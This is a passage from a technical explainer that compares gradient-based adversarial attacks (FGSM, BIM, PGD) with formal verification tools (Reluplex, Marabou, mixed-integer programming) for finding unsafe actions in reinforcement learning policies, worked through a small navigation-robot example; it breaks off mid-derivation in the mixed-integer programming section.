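# Gradient attacks and formal verification as ways of finding failures in reinforcement learning policies

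## Policies, failures and the two ways of searching for them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many thousands of rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the adjustable part is a neural network, and the finished network is the *policy*, a function from observations to actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) lists robot control, autonomous driving and medical treatment plans among its uses. In those settings one bad action can do real harm, and a policy with a high average reward can still take one.

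Two kinds of method search a trained policy for such actions. A gradient attack starts from one input and changes it step by step, using the slope of the network's output to move that output towards the unwanted action. Formal verification analyses a whole range of inputs at once to try to determine whether any of them produces that action. Which method finds more failures depends a good deal on how failure is defined.

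### A robot with seven distance sensors

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained policies for the Turtlebot 3, a research robot less than 20 cm in each dimension. The robot has to reach a target in an arena without using a map. It has seven laser sensors, 30° apart, and each measures the distance to the nearest object in its direction, up to one metre. The observation consists of nine numbers, the seven sensor readings plus the angle and distance to the target, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

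The policy network is tiny by current standards, with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs. Each output is a score for one action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. FORWARD moves it 5 cm, while LEFT and RIGHT turn it 30° on the spot. After each action, the sensors take new readings and the network runs again. An *episode* is a series of these cycles, from a starting position until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

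During training the reward at step $t$ was

$$R_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

with $d_{t-1}$ and $d_t$ standing for how far the robot was from its target before and after the step. Getting closer earns reward and every step costs a little, so short routes score best. On top of this came +1 for reaching the target and −1 for hitting an obstacle.

That formula penalises collisions but doesn't forbid them, and training maximises average reward. If a policy crashes in 2% of episodes and arrives in the rest, its average final bonus is 0.96 instead of 1. This small difference gives the training algorithm only a weak signal, and the policy looks fine on a chart of average reward.

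### Why testing misses rare failures

The obvious check is to run the policy many times and count. Amir and colleagues kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes, 780 of them, and on that measure there was little reason to prefer one to another. (A verifier later found a collision problem in 752.)

Counting failures in test episodes works well only when failures are common. If a policy completes $n$ independent episodes without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, gives this bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. A robot that completes 20 clean runs could therefore still crash about once every eight runs.

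By the same arithmetic, random testing takes a very large number of episodes when the failures that matter are very rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The median policy in their tests fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would have to run about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training. They also tried to rank 50 humanoid policies from different points in training by random testing. They found no failures in 36 of the 50, so the test could not show which of those 36 were better.

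A second problem, which running more episodes doesn't fix, is that a failure rate holds only for the conditions of the test. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) compute statistical upper bounds on failure rates for policies that they can run but not inspect. One policy, trained with an explicit safety constraint on a simulated walking task, failed in 0.8% of undisturbed episodes, with an upper bound of about 1%, well below their 5% limit. That bound was correct for undisturbed episodes, but the same policy failed in 91% of episodes when they added random noise to its observations at a level of 0.05.

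Bad inputs can also cluster in a small region of the input space. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such clusters in navigation policies and argue that ordinary test runs are unlikely to reach them. This is a reason to search for bad inputs deliberately rather than rely on sampling.

### From a wish to a query

A requirement such as "the robot must not drive into an obstacle" describes the world, so it must be restated as something a search method can check on the network, namely a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. The restated rule is the *property*, for example "never move forward when an obstacle is close ahead". The *query* is the question of whether any input in the allowed set makes the policy break that rule.

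Amir and colleagues limited the inputs for a forward collision as follows.

| Input | Allowed range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, the sensor pointing straight ahead | 0.135 to 0.185 | an obstacle too close for a step forward |
| $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_4, x_5, x_6$, the other sensors | 0.2 to 1 | enough room to turn |
| $x_7$, angle to the target | 0 to 1 | the target may lie in any direction |
| $x_8$, distance to the target | 0.2 to 1 | the robot has not yet arrived |

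The lower limit is 0.135 m because the laser unit sits in the middle of the robot, whose body keeps every obstacle at least that far away. The upper limit of 0.185 m adds 5 cm, the length of one step. The ranges for the other sensors matter for fairness, because a robot with obstacles on all sides has no good move, and we would learn little from a policy's failure there.

The condition on the outputs is that FORWARD wins:

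$$y_0 > y_1 \quad\text{and}\quad y_0 > y_2,$$

with $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the scores of FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. A shorter way to put this uses the *margin*, the score of the unwanted action minus the best score among the others, here $y_0 - \max(y_1, y_2)$. A positive margin means that the policy drives at the obstacle. An input inside the ranges with a positive margin is a *violation*, or counterexample.

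Checking one requirement usually takes several queries. A robot moving forward can also crash into an obstacle 30° to its left or right, so Amir and colleagues wrote two more queries, each with the close reading on a neighbouring sensor. They counted a violation only when the score for FORWARD exceeded the other scores by a small fixed amount, so a policy with no violations by their definition could still choose FORWARD by a narrower margin.

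The two definite answers to a query have names from logic. *SAT*, for "satisfiable", means that a violation exists, and the verifier returns the input that causes it. This can confuse newcomers, because SAT is the undesirable result. *UNSAT* means that no violation exists anywhere in the ranges.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Landers and Doryab use one with a single neuron, $r = \max(0,\, 2x + 8y)$, where $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1. If the query is whether $r$ can exceed 9, the answer is SAT, which one calculation confirms, since $x = y = 1$ gives 10. If the query is whether $r$ can exceed 10, the answer is UNSAT, because $2x$ is at most 2 and $8y$ is at most 8. This proves that none of the infinitely many possible inputs gives a value above 10, which no number of sampled points could have established. Real policies have many neurons in several layers,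 which makes the reasoning far harder, but SAT and UNSAT each keep the same meaning.

If a gradient attack finds no violation, the policy may be safe on that query, or the search may have missed one. A complete verifier, which settles every query if given enough time, returns a violation, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. A violation from either method is equally good evidence, because running the network once on the input confirms it. An attack can find violations on more queries than a complete verifier only if the verifier has a deadline, as every verifier does in practice. Both methods, in their usual form, also need access to the network's internals. When a vendor supplies a policy only as a remote service, as in the cases GS and colleagues have in mind, the tester has to run episodes and count failures instead.

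### Wide ranges and small disturbances

The forward-collision query covers a wide operating range: every arrangement of sensor readings that fits the description. Much of the literature on attacks is about a narrower question. Take one given observation $x_0$, on which the policy picks some action $c$. Does a small change to that observation change the action? Following Landers and Doryab, the allowed inputs are then

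$$\{x : \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon\},$$

and the property is that action $c$ keeps the highest score on all of them. With the most common way of measuring distance, each of the robot's nine inputs may move by up to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a laser reading of 0.60 may become anything from 0.59 to 0.61.

Both are queries in the same formal sense, and Corsi and colleagues write them in the same notation, changing only the allowed inputs and the output condition. People easily confuse them, but they are different questions, and we can infer very little about one from the answer to the other.

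A policy that always picks FORWARD passes every small-disturbance query, because no disturbance changes its action, but it violates the forward-collision query on every input. Another policy might never drive at a close obstacle, but switch between LEFT and RIGHT after a tiny change in one reading when both sides are equally clear. It fails the small-disturbance query there, even though the robot is safe.

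To check a policy over a wide operating range, a person has to define which actions are wrong. For a small disturbance, the standard of correctness is the policy's own action at $x_0$, whether or not that action is right. Small-disturbance queries are therefore easy to write, because they require no knowledge of robots. But a query that finds no failure covers only observations close to $x_0$, and a robot receives a new observation at every step.

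Gradient attacks and formal verification can each be applied to more than one kind of question. For instance, Amir and colleagues ran a gradient attack across the full ranges of their collision queries, starting from the centre.

### A violation is not yet a crash

A violation concerns one run of the network on one input. An *operational failure* is a bad outcome when the policy runs in a simulator or in the world, such as a robot hitting a wall or a humanoid falling over. Uesato and colleagues define failure in this second way, as something that happens during an episode. GS and colleagues do too, and they count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. They include the goal because a policy could otherwise avoid failure by ending every episode immediately.

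In the robot example the gap is fairly small. According to Amir and colleagues, if the policy breaks the forward-collision property, the robot hits the obstacle within two steps. They also argue that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, so any combination of readings within the ranges is possible. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often those readings occur. The robot's own earlier actions determine whether it ever reaches the bad position.

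In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measure the share of the input range on which a policy breaks a property. They warn that this share is not the probability of a violation in normal use, because some states come up far more often than others. A policy could break a property on a tenth of the range but never enter those states, while another could break it only on a very small part of the range that lies on the main route to the target.

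Some operational failures involve no single bad action. Amir and colleagues found policies that alternate between right and left turns for ever, so the robot never arrives even though each turn is harmless. To catch this, a query has to link several runs of the network, with each observation depending on the previous action. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) frame the verification of robot policies in general as a claim about every path the robot can take from a set of starting states. Such a claim is closer to what an operator cares about, but verifying it requires a model of the environment as well as the network.

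The claim that a method "finds more real failures" can mean that it finds genuine violations on more queries, which is what most direct comparisons count, or that it exposes more crashes, falls and dead ends in operation. A method could easily find violations on more queries without exposing any more failures in operation, if the extra violations are in states the robot never reaches.

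## How gradient attacks search for a violation

A gradient attack turns a query into an optimisation problem. The tester defines a score that is positive when the policy breaks the property, and each step changes the input to increase the score. If the score becomes positive, the current input is a violation and the search can stop.

### The number to push up

For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the obvious choice is the margin from the robot example. In general form, with $y_a(x)$ for the score of action $a$ on input $x$ and $k$ for the unwanted action, it is

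$$m(x) = y_k(x) - \max_{a \neq k} y_a(x).$$

In the robot's collision queries, the unwanted action $k$ is FORWARD. In a small-disturbance query, any action other than the original action $c$ counts as a violation, so the attack instead tries to increase $\max_{a \neq c} y_a(x) - y_c(x)$.

The attack uses scores because the chosen action stays the same under most small changes to the input and then switches abruptly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* when they attacked policies that play Atari games. One of their training methods, deep Q-learning, produces a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They converted these estimates into probabilities to get a usable gradient for constructing the attack, but did not change how the policy chose its actions.

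Their attack lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that this does not necessarily make the worst action more likely. Suppose an obstacle is ahead of the robot and the scores are 3.0 for LEFT, 2.9 for RIGHT and 1.0 for FORWARD. An attack that only lowers LEFT will probably produce RIGHT, which is harmless. Pattanaik and colleagues instead raise the probability of the action with the lowest estimated value in that state. This directs the search toward damaging mistakes without a hand-written rule, but it relies on their assumption that the policy's own value estimates are roughly right. If the tester has written a property, the margin already identifies the action to target.

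The margin also avoids a numerical problem with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which many attacks use. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. When the network is very confident, the gradient of this loss becomes tiny, and rounding errors can distort it. The margin's gradient doesn't shrink with confidence in this way. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats such rounding errors as one reason why attacks make networks look more robust than they are.

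For a policy that outputs a steering angle or a motor torque, the loss comes directly from the rule being tested, because there are no competing scores to compare. If output $j$ must stay below a limit $b$, the loss is $\pi_j(x) - b$, where $\pi_j(x)$ is that output on input $x$, and it is positive when the policy breaks the rule. To test small disturbances around an input $x_0$, the tester can set a tolerance $\tau$ for the change in output and use $\lVert \pi(x) - \pi(x_0) \rVert - \tau$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write every such rule as a requirement that $F(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in the given ranges. The attack then minimises $F$, which is the same as maximising $-F$. Their $F$ can include a model of how the system moves as well as the network.

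None of these losses measures whether a changed action does any harm later. Pattanaik and colleagues come closer by using a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. They look for a disturbed observation $x$ with a low value of $Q(x_0, \pi(x))$, where the policy picks its action from $x$ and the critic scores that action in the true state $x_0$. Attacks planned over a whole episode come even closer to measuring later harm.

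### One step or many

The gradient $\nabla m(x)$ lists, for each input, the rate at which the margin changes as that input grows. Backpropagation, which training also uses to adjust the network's weights, computes all these rates in one backward pass.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step,

$$x' = x_0 + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla m(x_0)),$$

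where the sign function replaces each slope by $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. Every input with a non-zero slope therefore moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. If the margin were a linear function with slopes $w_i$, this would be the best possible move within the limit, and it would raise the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

That sum grows with the number of inputs. The robot's policy has nine inputs. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With the same average slope, the same $\varepsilon$ has about 3,000 times the effect on the Atari policies. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues could often cut a policy's game score by half or more with a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

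Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM to the basic iterative method, or BIM. It takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla m(x_t))\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. When the query gives each input its own range, from $\ell_i$ to $h_i$, the allowed set is a box and projection clips each input, replacing any value below $\ell_i$ with $\ell_i$ and any value above $h_i$ with $h_i$. Kurakin and colleagues tried both the one-step and many-step methods on an image classifier, with pixel values from 0 to 255. One step roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest $\varepsilon$, and many small steps lowered it further for every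 $\varepsilon$ below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses the same update as BIM, so the two attacks make identical moves from the same start when the allowed set is a box. In practice, unlike BIM, PGD usually starts at a random point in the allowed set and then restarts from others. It is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Some versions use the gradient itself rather than its sign, so that inputs with steeper slopes move further.

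A small example shows the steps. Take a policy with two inputs, $p$ between 0.2 and 1 and $q$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that its margin is

$$m(p,q) = \max(0,\, 2p - q - 0.4) + 4\max(0,\, q - p - 0.3) - 1.8.$$

Each $\max(0, \cdot)$ is a ReLU, the most common kind of unit in these networks. It outputs its input if that is positive; otherwise it outputs zero and is inactive. The attack starts at the centre of the box with a step size of 0.2.

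| Step | $p$ | $q$ | First unit | Second unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

Only the first unit is active at the start, so the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the attack raises $p$ and lowers $q$. The third step would lead to $(1.2, -0.1)$, and projection brings it back to $(1, 0)$. Every later step ends at the same corner, where the margin is still negative.

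But the query does have a violation at $p = 0.2$, $q = 1$, where the second unit outputs 0.5 and the margin is +0.2. The attack went the other way because the second unit was inactive at every point it visited, so that unit contributed nothing to the gradient. At a different starting point, $(0.3, 0.8)$, the second unit is active, the gradient is $(-4, 4)$, and a single step of the same size reaches the violation.

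### How far an attack can travel

A signed step changes each input by $\alpha$ or leaves it alone. Clipping can only shorten that move, because the input was inside its range before the step. After $T$ steps, then,

$$|x_{T,i} - x_{0,i}| \le T\alpha \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

This product is the furthest the attack can move any one input. If every violation requires moving at least one input further than that, the attack will miss them all, whatever the gradients are.

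Kurakin and colleagues allowed for this by using a step size of 1 and setting the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 16$, that gives 20 steps, four more than needed to get from the original image to the edge of the allowed range.

The attack that Amir and colleagues ran on their robot policies had no such slack. They used BIM with 40 steps of 0.01 from the centre of each range, so the attack could move each input by at most 0.4. For a sensor with a range of 0.2 to 1, both ends are exactly 0.4 from the centre. The attack reaches an end only if all 40 steps go in the same direction, and one reversed step leaves it 0.02 short. The angle to the target runs from 0 to 1, so the attack can only try angles between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves out a fifth of the range on every policy. The front sensor's range is only 0.05 wide, so three steps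 are enough to get from its centre to either end.

More steps would fix this with little extra computation. A larger step would too, but it can jump over a narrow violation. The tester can also set the step for each input in proportion to the width of its range. Random starts require a longer reach, enough to cover the full width of each range, because the start may lie at one end and the violation at the other.

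*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses two step sizes for this kind of search on image networks. Its PGD takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$ from five starts and ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ from five starts. It also tries a single-step attack, then keeps whichever result lowers the margin of the correct class most. Ten small steps can cover exactly $\varepsilon$, while ten large ones can cover $2.5\varepsilon$, enough to cross the full allowed range of $2\varepsilon$.

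### Queries that also restrict the outputs

Clipping keeps the inputs within their ranges, but some queries also put conditions on the outputs. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, compare pairs of separately trained networks, $N_1$ and $N_2$, and ask how far apart their outputs can be. For two of their control tasks they need the largest gap among inputs on which both outputs have a given sign, for example

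$$\max_{x} |N_1(x) - N_2(x)| \quad \text{with} \quad N_1(x) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ N_2(x) \le 0.$$

No simple clipping rule exists for these conditions, because the inputs that satisfy them can form an irregular region. Their constrained PGD charges a penalty for breaking them:

$$L(x, \lambda) = |N_1(x) - N_2(x)| - \lambda_1 \max(0, N_1(x)) - \lambda_2 \max(0, N_2(x)).$$

The weights $\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0$ are Lagrange multipliers. Each penalty is zero while its condition holds and grows with the size of the breach. In each round, the algorithm first holds $x$ fixed and adjusts the multipliers to minimize $L$, which raises the weight on any condition that $x$ breaks. It then holds the multipliers fixed and runs ordinary PGD on $x$ to make $L$ large. Repeating these two steps should push the search towards inputs that satisfy the conditions and still have a large gap.

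The search doesn't always find a violation. If the penalties are too weak, it ends on an input that breaks a condition, and if they are too strong, it can get stuck in the first acceptable region it enters. Amir, Maayan and colleagues report that, for 47 of 120 pairs of networks on one task, the attack failed to produce outputs with both of the signs they needed.

Some conditions can be combined without multipliers. FORWARD must beat both LEFT and RIGHT, for example, and the margin covers both conditions by taking the smaller of the two leads. The same method could extend to the robot that alternates between turning right and left forever. Amir and colleagues left loops out of their attack on the robot because they consider gradient methods unsuited to properties that span several steps. The difficulty seems more practical than fundamental, at least for the two-step loop. After a 30° turn,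 six of the seven sensor readings are shifted copies of earlier ones, the distance to the target stays the same and the angle changes by a known amount, so ten free numbers determine both observations. An attack could search over those ten numbers to increase the smaller of two margins, one for turning right at the first step and one for turning left at the second.

### Cost and evidence

Each step of BIM or PGD takes a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient. For the robot's network, which has layers of 9, 16, 16 and 3 units, that comes to 896 multiplications per step. A complete attack of 40 steps needs about 36,000, which is trivial for any modern processor. More complex attacks need a little more computation. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), for instance, adds a second forward pass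 to each step.

The computation required grows with the size of the network but doesn't depend on the width of the input ranges. This is why testers can attack policies that take images, which have tens of thousands of inputs. Runs from different starting points are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Li and colleagues begin their verification procedure by running PGD from a large batch of starting points, and stop as soon as any run finds a violation.

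A successful attack produces a specific input. Running the policy once on that input confirms the violation, so nobody has to trust the attack or its software. An engineer can also look at the sensor readings and judge whether the situation is realistic.

### Local maxima and restarts

The corner where the example got stuck is a local maximum. The margin there is higher than at any nearby point in the box, but it is higher still elsewhere. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) gives two general conditions under which the search stops: the gradient is zero, or the input lies on the boundary and the gradient points straight out of the allowed set. Either can happen far from the highest point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that gradient methods therefore don't guarantee a nearly optimal answer, and describes random starts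 and adjusted step sizes as heuristics.

Restarts are the usual remedy. In this example, an attack that starts at a random point in the box has a 15.6% chance of ending at the violation, a 68.8% chance of climbing to the wrong corner, and a 15.6% chance of starting where both units are inactive. Inputs with a positive margin take up 0.16% of the box, so one random start with gradient steps is 100 times as likely to succeed as one random guess.

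If a share $s$ of starting points leads to a violation, the chance that at least one of $n$ random starts succeeds is $1 - (1-s)^n$. Ten starts give 82% in the example. A 95% chance takes about $3/s$ starts, and this number can be large when there are many inputs. Suppose the attack on the robot succeeds only if each of the nine inputs starts in the correct half of its range. Then $s$ is $1/512$, and a 95% chance takes about 1,500 starts. Because the tester doesn't know $s$ in advance, no number of restarts makes the search complete.

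Mądry and colleagues found that local maxima are less of a problem than this suggests. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They argue from this that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, although they accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* also found little benefit from restarts. Its rankings of 20 networks were almost the same with one restart as with five.

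Both results are for small disturbances to images. Over a wide operating range, the policy may behave quite differently in different parts of the box, as in the two-input example, and there is much less reason to expect all the local maxima to be equally high. So restarts probably matter more for the robot's collision queries than the image results suggest. Amir and colleagues ran a single attack from the centre, which is a weak search by current standards. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls 20 steps of PGD with random starts and several restarts a strong first baseline, and recommends adding other kinds of attack.

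### Flat regions and misleading slopes

Where both ReLU units in the example are inactive, the margin is constant at −1.8. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. Inputs at which every relevant unit is inactive should be less common in a larger network. But the attack can also fail when only the units that matter for finding the violation are inactive, as in the run from the centre, where the gradient was nonzero but led towards the wrong local maximum.

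Attackers can escape a flat region by restarting or by using a search that needs no gradient. Pattanaik and colleagues, for example, also tried adding random noise to the observation several times and keeping the version that led to the worst action. Square Attack, a common choice for images, changes randomly placed square patches. Without a gradient to guide them, these searches are less efficient, and they can take a very long time to find a violation when only a few of many possible inputs cause one.

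A non-zero gradient can also point the wrong way. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the slope at a point holds only within that point's linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that straight lines leading away from images pass through more pieces in the FGSM direction than in random directions, so the slope that FGSM uses becomes inaccurate unusually quickly. Mądry and colleagues found successful disturbances that pointed against the gradient at the original image. Recomputing the gradient after each small step, as BIM and PGD do, helps a good deal if successive gradients roughly agree.

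Gradient attacks sometimes fail to find a violation. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier in two ways. One version learned from labelled examples, as usual, and the other learned by reinforcement, guessing a class for each image and earning a reward of 1 for a correct guess. On a standard set of small photographs, PGD with 250 steps cut the first version's accuracy to 5% but left the second's at 56%.

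Most of the reinforcement-trained network's apparent safety was illusory. When Zou and colleagues tested it on altered images that PGD had found by attacking the ordinary network, its accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 49% on images made by attacking a reinforcement-trained network directly. The failures existed, but the network's own gradients did not lead to them, which is called gradient masking. The two networks did about equally badly against AutoAttack, a package of several attacks, scoring 17% and 15% on one of its components.

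Zou and colleagues measured how well each gradient agreed with the one before it during the attack, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The ordinary network scored about 0.8 and the reinforcement-trained one about −0.2, so the attack's steps on the latter partly cancelled out. The reinforcement-trained network's gradients were also about a sixth as large. This version of PGD makes every step the same length, so the smaller gradients didn't shorten the steps, but each step made less progress.

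These were classifiers making one decision per image, so we can't conclude that control policies also mask their gradients. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a single gradient attack on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Checking the attack itself

A common check for gradient masking is to give the attack more steps and restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) does this for an image classifier that kept 52.23% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy hardly fell with the larger budgets, and the paper concludes that the classifier's gradients are sound. This suggests that the attack had found nearly all the failures it could. But if the gradients are bad at every starting point, extra runs will have the same problem, and the check can find nothing wrong even when violations exist.

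A different kind of attack makes a better check. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard. AutoAttack includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest input the model classifies differently, and Square Attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image networks and found that the same attack could be close to the best in one software library and far worse in another, often because of a detail such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A report that a policy "survived PGD" therefore means little unless it gives the starts, the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the software.

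Even a careful search that finds nothing does not prove that no violation exists. If 1,000 independent random starts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of starting points would lead this attack to a violation. That figure describes the attack's chance of success, not how often a working robot would meet a violation. Repeating the attack from a fixed start, such as the centre, gives no such bound because the result is always the same.

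## How formal verification searches, and what its answers guarantee

A verifier divides the allowed inputs into parts. For each part it tries either to prove that the margin cannot be positive or to find an input where it is. A policy with a single input is enough to show how this differs from an attack. Suppose its margin is

$$m(x) = 8\max(0,\, x - 0.9) + \max(0,\, 0.4 - x) - 0.5, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

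Both ReLU units are inactive when $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.9, and the margin there is −0.5. As $x$ falls below 0.4, the second unit raises the margin slowly, to −0.1 at $x = 0$. As $x$ rises above 0.9, the first unit raises the margin steeply, and it is positive once $x$ passes 0.9625. Violations therefore occur in the last 3.75% of the range.

A gradient attack that starts at $x = 0.5$ never moves, because the gradient there is zero. At 0.3 the slope is −1, so an attack that starts there moves down to $x = 0$ and stops with a margin of −0.1. Only starts above 0.9 lead to a violation. If the tester picks $n$ starting points uniformly at random, they all miss with probability $0.9^n$, which is 35% for ten starts and just under 5% for 29.

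A simple verifier instead works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can contribute, and adds them up.

| Range of $x$ | First unit adds | Second unit adds | Margin lies between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.5 and 0.7 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.5 and −0.1 | safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 and 0.3 | undecided |

The upper bound of 0.7 on the whole range is inconclusive, because the real margin may never get that high. The verifier splits the range once, at 0.5, and proves the left half safe. The right half is still undecided, so the verifier tries $x = 1$, finds a margin of 0.3, and returns SAT.

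If the first unit's weight were 4 instead of 8, the same split would give an upper bound of −0.1 on both halves, and the answer would be UNSAT.

### Splitting on ReLU units: Reluplex and Marabou

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which of its units are active. The example has two units, so there are four cases. The two units can't both be active, because $x$ would have to be above 0.9 and below 0.4. In the other three cases the margin is $-0.5$, $-0.1 - x$ or $8x - 7.7$. A linear programming solver, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, finds a maximum of 0.3 for the last of these.

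A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ cases. The robot's policy has 32 hidden units, so it has up to 4.3 billion cases, which would take about 50 days to check at one case per millisecond.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by building on the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that starts with values outside some of the limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its value before the $\max(0, \cdot)$ and one for its value after, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the $\max(0, \cdot)$ of the first.

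The paper's worked example is a network with one input and two hidden units, whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can be at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5. To keep the output equal to the sum of the units' after-values, it also raises the first unit's after-value to 0.5. That unit's before-value is still 0, so the algorithm changes it to 0.5, which requires an input of 0.5. The second unit's before-value becomes −0.5, and its after-value correctly stays at 0. Every condition now holds, so the answer is SAT, and the algorithm never had to split a unit into its active and inactive cases.

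Repairs don't always succeed this easily, so Katz and colleagues split a unit after repairing it five times. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents delaying splits as the key idea of Reluplex, though the number of cases can still explode in the worst case. Each split also tightens the limits on other units and may show that some of them are always active or always inactive. In Katz and colleagues' tests, splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

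Those tests used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and its output is advice to carry on or make one of four turns. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Harder properties took much longer. Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one property, about a distant, slow intruder, on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

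Tools have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on the same queries and hardware of equal cost. The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

Marabou, which Amir and colleagues used on their robot policies, is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a default search that adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from agreeing and tries to reduce the total to zero. When the search has to split, it picks the unit with the largest effect on the total. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors, by default splitting the input ranges if there are ten inputs or fewer and splitting on units otherwise.

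### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach hands the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser. Take a unit with value $z$ before the ReLU and $y$ after it, and suppose we know that $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, with $\ell < 0 < u$. A switch $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - \ell\,(1 - \delta).$$

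When $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $y = z$, and when $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. The rest of the network is already linear. The solver maximises the margin under these conditions, and a positive maximum means that a violation exists.

To begin with, the solver lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound. In the example, $z$ lies between −0.9 and 0.1 for the first unit and between −0.6 and 0.4 for the second. Fractional switches then allow the first unit at most $0.1x$ and the second at most $0.4(1 - x)$, so

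$$m(x) \le 0.8x + 0.4(1 - x) - 0.5 = 0.4x - 0.1.$$

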